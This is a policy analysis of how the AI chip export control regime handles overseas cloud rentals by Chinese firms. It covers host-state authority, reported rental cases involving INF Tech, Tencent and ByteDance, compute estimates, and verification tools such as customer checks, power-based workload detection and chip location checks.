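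The United States has the most unusual claim to authority, because the rental takes place in Malaysia between a Singaporean and a Chinese company, using chips that may never have been in the United States. The owner or operator of a foreign data center may need BIS authorization to start using its existing chips for a restricted buyer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). American officials cannot go to Johor and shut down a data center, so their authority depends largely on the operator's fear of losing its supply of chips.

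A host country can stop a rental by itself, but it needs help from abroad to keep one going. If the United States ordered the operator to drop the tenant and Malaysia forbade it, the operator would have to disobey one of them. Malaysia could arrest the local managers and stop anyone from removing the servers, but it would struggle to keep the service running for long if the parent company withdrew its engineers and the vendor stopped supplying software and spare parts. If Malaysia wanted the tenant out, it could disconnect the chips the same day, even if the other four governments objected.

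Disputes about records may be more common. Malaysia might, for example, forbid the subsidiary to tell foreigners who its customers are. The American rule requires exporters to look into a data center's customers, and The National Law Review explains that a data center's failure to provide enough information is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. The next shipment would probably not leave, even if Malaysia's secrecy law were valid.

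If Singapore ordered the parent company to hand over records from Johor and Malaysia prohibited it, the company would again have to choose which government to obey. *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) discusses a partly similar real case, *King v. OVH*, in which a Canadian production order required a European cloud company to provide data it held in the European Union. That case is about evidence, and an order to stop renting out chips might go differently. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate claims made through operators with the host countries, as it did over data after the CLOUD Act. Until the governments agree, the company will probably obey whichever one can hurt it more.

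### Binding the operators instead

If home governments can make companies obey them, the coalition may not need the hosts at all. It could require its own operators to identify their customers, keep records and cut off restricted buyers worldwide. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators may be the United States' second most far-reaching means of influencing AI development abroad, after chip export controls. Unlike a ban on new shipments, an order to an operator also applies to chips already installed. It can take effect within days, without negotiations with thirty hosts.

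This objection is strong for denial, at least where American companies run most of the chips. But locally owned operators have no home government other than the host. They account for 19 percent of the AI investment in the study, and they probably run some of the projects without an identified operator. The remaining option is to threaten the supply of new chips. This threat applies to almost everyone, since Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, but it works slowly.

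Host states can also change who operates a data center. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers with different requirements for European ownership and location, and aims to keep non-European companies from running the infrastructure for sensitive work. Whyman (2025) argues in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* that such controls raise costs and slow growth, so many countries may decide against strict versions. A coalition that relied on American operators and ignored the hosts would give those countries another reason to adopt strict controls anyway.

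In an extreme case, a host could nationalise the data center. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI companies with the American and British oil companies that held exclusive land rights in the Middle East before governments there nationalised the industry. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because AI, unlike oil, doesn't have to come from a particular place. A host that seized a data center would also have trouble replacing the chips, but it would have the existing ones, and the operator's home state could no longer reach them through the operator.

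Even if an American operator complied fully, verification would still require the host state's permission, because a rival government's inspectors could not enter the country without it.

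## How restricted buyers rent chips abroad

Unlike an inspector, a foreign tenant can use a data center for years without sending anyone there. Chinese companies have rented American-designed chips since at least March 2023. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* excerpts a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a voice-recognition company the US government blacklisted in 2019, was renting NVIDIA's A100, the predecessor of the H100, at that time.

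### What crosses the border

When a buyer rents chips abroad, only data, code, finished weights and answers to users' requests cross the border. Even the training data can be sent over the internet. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in a little over half a day. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

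Unlike hourly cloud customers, who use machines the provider already owns until a job is done, a customer leasing a cluster reserves thousands of chips for years, sometimes before the operator has bought them. The operator can use the contract to justify the purchase. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

The data-center operator buys the servers, and the restricted buyer signs only the lease, perhaps through an intermediary. The export paperwork therefore shows a sale to the operator, for example an Indonesian telephone company.

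The type of service affects how much the provider can see of a tenant's work. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief on a bill in Congress, distinguishes "bare-metal" rental, in which the tenant gets the machines themselves, from a managed platform. A tenant can train a model on either. The provider of a managed platform runs more of the software, so it can probably see more of the work, while a bare-metal provider may see little beyond power use and network traffic.

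### Renting compared with owning

A restricted buyer that wants to own NVIDIA's best chips generally has to smuggle them, which is expensive. In October 2026, a rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly cost $2.8 million in China (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The B300 and B200 are part of Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

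Renting avoids most of this markup. The Japanese company Datasection, for example, agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips and signed a contract worth $406 million to rent out their capacity. At the October markup, the hardware alone would have cost about $1.3 billion, though the comparison is crude because the chips and dates differ. Chinese tenants may still get worse terms than others. Tom's Hardware mentions a proposal that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

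Renting also makes it easier to get a large cluster. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, noted in May that licenses reportedly capped purchases of the older H200 at 75,000 chips per customer, while chips of any generation could be rented without a cap. Smuggled chips may be hard to use at scale because NVIDIA would not service a cluster of them, though ChinaTalk leaves open how well other engineers could keep one running.

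Renting and smuggling are harder to compare on secrecy. An intermediary can hide the customer's name, but the operator's staff and business partners may work out who it is. Barron's learned about one rental from a person who had come across the connection through business in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Smugglers have to hide the purchase, but once the chips are in China, foreigners have little chance of finding out what they are used for.

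The biggest disadvantage of renting is that others can cut off access. The operator can switch off the chips, and NVIDIA can pressure the operator. In the summer of 2026, according to unnamed sources, NVIDIA told cloud companies verbally that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* adds that this applied only to future contracts. After the November 2026 rule, chip sellers reportedly went further and refused to supply any cloud company that rented even part of its capacity to Chinese firms (Leon, *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*).

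In early November, after a scandal involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, some Chinese companies contacted data centers about reserving capacity before Washington could act, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters report in The Business Times.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up working on AI for finance and health, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that NVIDIA sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat had reportedly already secured INF Tech as a customer. Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted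 in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that a company in Jakarta operates the chips and that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. The case is evidence of remote access rather than diversion, so PC Gamer's statement that the chips "made their way to China" is misleading.

### Tencent in Japan and Australia

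A month later, the Financial Times and Barron's named Tencent as the customer for Blackwell chips owned by Datasection, which had recently moved from marketing software into AI data centers. ServerNews' Russian-language *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* gives the most detailed summary of the Financial Times report. Datasection signed a $406 million contract in July 2025, and 5,000 B200 chips for a site near Osaka arrived in August. A second contract, worth about $800 million, was for a site in Sydney. In December, Datasection announced that the first 10,000 B300 chips for Sydney would cost $521 million. Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* describes the same order as 1,250 servers made by Inventec.

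The 15,000 B200 chips seem to consist of 5,000 in Japan and 10,000 in Australia, but later accounts tend to simplify this. The Carnegie Endowment describes a deal for 15,000 chips, and a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says Tencent has access to all of them through a Japanese provider. The Financial Times, as quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, says only that the customer gets "a significant portion" of the 15,000.

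Datasection has announced the chip orders and a large customer, but the claim that the customer is Tencent comes from unnamed sources. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. The Financial Times's sources say that a Tokyo company called NowNaw acts as the intermediary. The companies say they obey all applicable laws, and Datasection says that NVIDIA and the US Commerce Department approved its use of the chips.

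### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has the largest plans of the three. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 12 March 2026, said ByteDance planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, in Malaysia with the Southeast Asian company Aolani Cloud. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani then operated. Aolani would own and run the cluster, and Aivres, the server maker in the Indonesian case, would supply it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

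These reports show that the cluster was planned, not that it was finished. A smaller rental seems to have existed already. *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026) says Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. NVIDIA said it had no objection as long as the cluster complied with export controls. ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

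ByteDance is not on the Entity List, but it still needs a license to buy the chips because its headquarters are in China. Aolani did not need a license on the basis of where it is headquartered.

### A rental in an allied country

Japan is a supplier state that almost any coalition would want as a member, but it is also a host state that could cause concern. It is a close ally of the United States, and its companies make equipment that chip factories need. Yet Tencent was the only customer of the data center near Osaka, according to the Financial Times.

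Neither the alliance nor Japan's position in the supply chain prevented the rental. A coalition that agreed only on who could buy chips would have had no reason to object, since Datasection was an acceptable buyer. ServerNews also mentions measures to keep the company outside certain Japanese laws, including one on foreign exchange. That law may be the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which Japan also uses for export controls.

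Japan has unusually complete legal power over the Osaka site because it is both the host state and the operator's home state. In Sydney, it is only the operator's home state, and Australia is the host. But the United States might be able to end the rentals without either government's help. Datasection wants more than 100,000 accelerators, so it cannot easily risk its future supply. Its contracts also reportedly let it withdraw if American rules on China change.

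The November 2026 rule's license requirement for large rentals also applies to data centers in allied countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If Datasection still serves Tencent, it would have until about 17 February 2027.

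Datasection did not expect losing a customer to hurt much. It thought demand was strong enough that it could find others, and that at worst it would have to stop for, "say, a week". If so, denying the customer access to the chips does not require Japan's agreement in this case. A coalition that wanted to inspect the Osaka machines would still have to ask the Japanese government.

### How much Chinese companies rent

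The three cases cover about 53,000 chips, including those planned in Malaysia and all 15,000 of Datasection's. If each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the total is roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents, only about an eighth of ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate of the computing power Chinese companies can use remotely.

ChinaTalk made that estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, within a range the analyst considers plausible, and adds up the results. The inputs included known or suspected clusters in Southeast Asia, the most important of which was a ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Johor. The simulation also used ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals.

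ChinaTalk's estimates for chips at home come from sales figures, company reports and a separate simulation of smuggling:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

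The chips in China add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, so renting increases the total by a little over half. If the 1.8 million figure is right, rented chips make up between about 25 and 50 percent of the computing power Chinese companies can use. Smuggling could change these figures a lot. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

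King instead estimates lower and upper limits on how many chips Chinese companies rent. The lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from reported rentals. For the upper limit, King starts with the 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies without a cloud business, and the chips that leading American AI developers use. That leaves about 9 million available for rent. Chinese companies would have to rent all of them to reach the upper limit, and King thinks the true number is probably near the lower one.

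According to King, renting even 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by about 60 percent. ChinaTalk's rental figure is larger but adds a smaller percentage, so the two must be using different totals for computing power inside China. King's percentage implies a total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI's figures suggest for legal purchases and domestic production, excluding smuggled chips.

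The close match between ChinaTalk's two estimates of China's total only weakly supports the rental figure. For the second, demand-based estimate, ChinaTalk calculated that known workloads required about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20 percent of all chips were in use at any time, which gave a total of 2.8 million. Assuming 10 percent would have doubled the total to 5.6 million.

These totals also ignore differences in quality. The rented chips include the newest NVIDIA models, while ChinaTalk is unsure whether Chinese chips perform as advertised. Because of network delays, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large-scale training, but a reader objected that rules on exporting Chinese user data were probably the bigger barrier. The reader seems right about the delays, since Alibaba and ByteDance train models in leased clusters abroad, as TechSpot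 also reports.

### Whether rental helps or harms control

Critics argue that rental defeats the purpose of chip controls, because a company can train the same model on rented hardware as on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this case to the Senate in February 2026, in a letter also signed by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. The letter warns that civilian AI can quickly be put to military use, and cites a Georgetown study of Chinese military contracts for AI in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. A ban limited to known military companies would therefore miss many of these suppliers. BIS (2026) likewise presents the November rule as a way to stop companies circumventing existing restrictions.

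The letter offers evidence that iFlytek could still rent chips while under sanctions, but it does not show that anyone used rented chips for a particular weapon or military system. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

NVIDIA defends overseas clouds mainly on commercial grounds, arguing that American companies need data centers with American chips to compete worldwide. Rental can also be defended on security grounds, because a rented chip stays in a known building where the operator can turn it off, while a smuggled chip is out of reach for good. Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent shows that this kind of control can work. A ban on renting could also send some customers back to smugglers. Reuters reported that traders in China began stockpiling restricted chips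 in November because they expected tougher enforcement. However, smuggled chips sell for almost five times the normal price, so they probably could not replace most of the rented capacity.

So far, rented computing power has been monitored much less than this argument assumes. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. King is not aware of any provider that gives the figure to the US government. NVIDIA now reportedly requires its Fleet Intelligence tracking for Southeast Asian companies that want to become official cloud partners, but a chip's location does not identify the final customer.

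The value of being able to switch off the chips also depends on what the tenant uses them for. Moonshot has reportedly discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models for users. If the operator cut Moonshot off, its service would immediately lose that capacity. A tenant that rents chips to train a model can download the weights when training finishes and use them elsewhere, so the operator would have to cut it off during the training run.

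## Controlling use compared with controlling fabrication

A data-center operator can cut off a tenant in the middle of a training run. A chip supplier usually cannot, because chips keep working after they are sold. The supplier can withhold only parts, support and future deliveries. The second premise of the argument for giving host states a seat is that a coalition needs to control how chips are used as well as who gets them. How much point-of-use control adds depends partly on how long old chips stay useful.

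### How long a cutoff takes to work

Suppose operators in some country have 100 units of computing power when the suppliers stop all deliveries, and that they retire 20 percent of what is left each year. After t years they have

100 × 0.8^t

units. Half the stock is gone after about three years, but a third of it is still running after five.

At this rate a chip lasts five years on average. Good public data on the lifetime of advanced AI chips are scarce, since most of the chips are younger than that. Customers with five- to seven-year reservations in Southeast Asia presumably expect the chips to be worth renting for that long. An average life of seven years would leave 46 units after five years instead of 33. The cutoff could also change the rate. Owners keep old machines longer if they cannot replace them, but broken machines are harder to repair without the vendor.

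Meanwhile, everyone else keeps buying, and Stanford HAI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold per year. In the table, the frontier (the computing power of the leading developers) also starts at 100 and grows at that rate. The last column assumes instead that the frontier only doubles each year.

| Years after cutoff | Installed stock | Frontier | Stock as share of frontier | Share if frontier doubles yearly |
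|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80 | 330 | 24% | 40% |
| 2 | 64 | 1,089 | 6% | 16% |
| 3 | 51 | 3,594 | 1.4% | 6% |
| 5 | 33 | 39,135 | under 0.1% | 1% |

A developer that wants to keep up with the leaders is therefore in serious trouble within two years, even though most of its chips still work. This strongly supports controlling fabrication. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and operators retire a fifth of their stock each year, about three-quarters of the computing power in service a year from now will come from chips that have not yet been delivered, and whoever controls the supply of new chips will soon control nearly all computing power.

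Old chips still matter if the goal is to keep computing power below a fixed limit rather than to stay ahead of rivals. In the earlier test, outsiders could rent 500,000 H100-equivalents in a hypothetical host state, and the coalition could tolerate 100,000. Cutting off the supply of new chips would, on its own, take a little over seven years to reduce the stock to that level. For about five years, the stock would remain large enough to train a model that exceeds the hypothetical cap of 10^27 operations, which about 160,000 H100s could reach in 90 days. If a developer could hide a training run for a whole year, the stock would remain large enough for about eleven years. These periods could be longer, because more efficient training methods let developers get a better model out of the same chips.

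### The two controls compared

Speed is only one of the differences:

| | Fabrication control | Point-of-use control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A few designers, chipmakers and toolmakers | Many operators, in more than thirty countries |
| Speed | Affects the next shipment, but the installed stock shrinks over years | Can take effect the same day |
| Reversibility | Suppliers can approve a refused sale later, but cannot recall a chip | Operators can cut off access and restore it |
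| Precision | A buyer or a whole country | A tenant, and sometimes a workload |
| What the controller sees | Sales and shipments | Customers, chip numbers and hours, but often not the work itself |
| Cost of a mistaken approval | Years of use by the wrong owner | Whatever the tenant does before somebody notices |
| Usual evasion | Smuggling, shell companies, resale | Intermediaries, split rentals, disguised workloads |

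Fabrication control can be very imprecise when suppliers do not trust their buyers. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The licensing requirement for those countries also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional base in Malaysia. He supports extra safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region", since customers who had already passed his company's checks now face more.

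Mistaken approvals are harder to correct for chip sales than for rentals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA has since halted its H200 shipments to China. If the chips had already arrived, the US government could not have recovered them by revoking its approval. With a rental, the operator can at least stop further use.

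Neither control is hard to evade at present. Bloomberg found NVIDIA Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. The supplier presumably considered that customer acceptable. Rental customers can also use a front company, as Tencent reportedly did in Japan.

### Customer checks and cloud providers as regulators

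The most developed form of use control is checking who the customer is. Banks do this under "know your customer" rules against money laundering, and Egan and Heim have proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. A provider would ask for the customer's name, ultimate owner and reason for renting, and look for signs that the answers were false.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods that governments or companies could put in place within about a year to verify compliance with chip controls. One is enhanced customer checks, in which exporters use specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. They consider this an established method of medium effectiveness, but the checks happen before a sale and cannot show what the customer does afterwards. They give a low rating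 to comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business. INF Tech would probably have passed that comparison in Indonesia, since it does work on AI for finance and health.

Audits of how much capacity a cloud provider gives each customer come closer to continuous control. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as medium in effectiveness, but nobody yet uses them to verify chip controls. Auditors would probably need to combine the records of several providers. If providers had to report any customer with more than 1,000 chips, a customer could rent 900 from each of ten providers and never be reported. Chips spread across ten sites would be awkward for training a large model but would work well enough for serving users. To keep the chips together, the customer could instead use ten shell companies that each rent 900 chips in the same building.

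BIS could not do much of this checking itself. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated, and they think even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do the checking, but no accreditation system exists.

Heim and co-authors give cloud providers a larger role. In their 2024 proposal, which both Ansari and Richardson and colleagues take up, providers would be intermediary regulators with four jobs:

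- Securing the systems on which developers train and store their models.
- Keeping records of who uses how much computing power.
- Verifying what developers claim about their use of it.
- Enforcing the rules, if necessary by ending a customer's access.

Cloud providers already have much of the information needed to control use, and they can cut off a customer's access. A government that regulates a few dozen of them does not have to find every AI developer. However, providers earn money from the customers they are supposed to police. Banks have the same conflict of interest, but the state where a bank operates can revoke its license. For a cloud company in Jakarta, the Indonesian government has the equivalent authority. The United States can impose some duties on foreign providers, as it does through the November 2026 rule, but those duties are only as effective as its ability to punish providers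 that carry them out badly.

Customer checks are also easier for training models than for running them. A training customer typically makes one large, long-term commitment. A model service may handle enormous numbers of requests from other programs, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how providers would apply the same checks to those requests. Inspecting individual requests would also intrude much further on users' privacy than recording who rented a cluster.

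### Reporting and detecting training runs

Rules on large training runs usually apply above a set number of operations. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer has extra obligations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. If H100 chips run at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, as assumed earlier, about 1,600 of them would reach the European threshold in 90 days, and about 16,000 would reach the American one.

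An operator can partly check a developer's report without seeing any code, because the number of chips multiplied by the hours gives an upper limit on the work done. Five thousand H100s running at full 8-bit speed for 90 days could perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. A tenant renting those chips could not have crossed the American threshold in that time but might easily have crossed the European one.

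Developers have ways around a threshold, however. Ansari lists four from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model that someone has already trained, and using more computing power when the model runs. To illustrate the last, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in another that makes many attempts at each answer. A regulator that looks only at training would miss the computing used for those extra attempts. Rental records might show it, because the chips involved still have to be housed somewhere.

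Reports and rental records both depend on somebody telling the truth, so researchers are trying to recognise training from physical traces. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a coil-shaped current probe to record the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They collected 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The step in which the chip updates the weights made training particularly easy to recognise.

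They then altered training programs in four ways to make them look like inference. A detector strengthened against such disguises, but not trained on the one it faced, caught at least 99 percent of the training for three of the four. That is impressive for one chip, but a large data center has tens of thousands, often running different jobs for different tenants, and a coalition would not want to attach a probe to each.

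One alternative is to measure the power use of the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data center in which one main job, either training or inference, runs over a background of smaller ones. It considers both operators who try to hide the main job and other loads that resemble training. The researchers had no real power data, so they generated data with a mathematical model. Their results show that the idea is worth trying, but not that it works. If the method works, the host would be well placed to use it, because its electricity company controls the line into the building. Ordinary billing meters would probably be too slow, because they average out the rapid changes that distinguish one job from another.

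### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Other instruments check where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on how far the chip is from the server.

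Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip in Johor and gets a reply after 5 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key or finding a faster route for the signal. The measurement could not show whether the chip was in Johor, in Singapore or on the nearest Indonesian islands.

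Researchers differ on how ready the method is. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective and achievable within about a year, though it reveals little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls its precision relatively low and estimates that it will take two to four years to be ready. Low precision matters less for export controls, where the question is usually whether the chip is in China, than for a treaty that requires each chip to stay in a declared building.

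Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and roughly $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, about the price of four to twenty-one racks of B300 chips. The more serious commercial objection is that foreign customers may distrust chips that an American agency can locate.

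The Chip Security Act would make exporters use some version of these checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and the Secretary of Commerce can waive parts that would harm American competitiveness.

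The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including location signals and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a customer could prepare for the visit. The objection seems right, but the department could still make the audits random.

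In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

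NVIDIA's later conduct supports Foster's account. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, its Fleet Intelligence software began as an optional service that uses signal delays to estimate a chip's location, about as accurately as an internet address can be located. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Even if all of these were B200s, they would be only about 1.5 percent of the world's AI computing power. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

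The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

Location checks extend fabrication control by making it harder to divert a chip after the sale. Even if the act passes and works perfectly, it will not solve the rental problem, because the chips in the INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance cases were where they were supposed to be. The act also seems to exclude older chips unless somebody exports or transfers them again, which would leave much of the existing stock uncovered for years.

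### Which control should come first

The case for controlling fabrication first is largely practical. A few companies make the chips, and no one can replace those companies quickly. Everyone later in the supply chain depends on them, so one condition of sale can reach thousands of operators and tenants. A coalition with limited staff would get far more from supervising a few factories than from visiting hundreds of data centers.

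The same logic applies one step earlier, to the tools used to make chips. The MATCH Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would further restrict the chipmaking tools that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. Eastland reports that the United States would first negotiate with its allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies itself. Under the current version, toolmakers would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. These machines need regular maintenance, so the supplier keeps some power over them after the sale. Installed AI chips need much less maintenance. However, the controls cost the suppliers revenue, and ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its total in 2026.

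The first argument for controlling use is that chips are general-purpose. The same H100 can translate hotel reviews or train a model that a coalition wants to prohibit, and no one can tell at the factory which it will do. Suppliers can choose who buys their chips but not who rents them, as the Datasection case showed. Restricting sales to outsiders also does not help a coalition limit what its own members train. To control use, someone has to examine the data center, or at least its records.

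Both arguments seem right, but for different goals. For denial, fabrication control should come first, because otherwise there would soon be too many chips in too many places to supervise. Use control then deals with rentals. For monitoring and verification, fabrication control mainly supplies a list of chips to check. The second premise therefore holds most clearly for those two goals, though they depend on the least mature instruments.

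### Whether suppliers can control use without the host

Supplier states or NVIDIA could provide the use control that a coalition needs. Supplier states could make it a condition of sale, and the November 2026 rule already extends American licensing to some uses of installed chips. NVIDIA can require tracking software. Companies that want more chips may well agree to such terms. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its Malaysian customers get approval.

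An operator has a reason to comply as long as it expects to profit more from future chips than it would lose by dropping a tenant. Datasection is therefore an easy case, while an operator with a full building and one Chinese tenant on a seven-year lease is a much harder one.

Suppliers also have trouble checking whether anyone keeps the conditions. Avellar and Grunewald point out that foreign resellers are liable under American export law, and BIS can fine them without anyone's permission. But an arrest abroad requires extradition. Tracking chips that a foreign company has bought requires its records and possibly a visit, which may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers already smuggled to China. One defendant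 allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. A host's police and customs service could investigate a suspicious company long after an inspection ends.

The host needs the suppliers' information too. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its chips so that the government can help prevent unauthorised reexports. Combining the supplier's sales records with the host's local records would expose more diversion than either could alone. Governments and companies would have to share these records, but not every host would have to join the coalition.

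When the goal is denial, a coalition can probably use supplier leverage to get most of the control over use that it needs from operators that depend on new chips. It needs the host state for the rest, and for any evidence that has to convince a rival.

### If other chips become good substitutes

Most of this leverage depends on the lack of a good alternative to American-designed chips. Transformer wrote in 2025 that burdensome tracking could make Chinese suppliers such as Huawei more attractive, but that they were still far behind in quality and scale. China was reportedly trying to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese companies still rented slightly more computing power abroad than they got from Chinese-made chips at home, so China probably has few good chips to spare for export.

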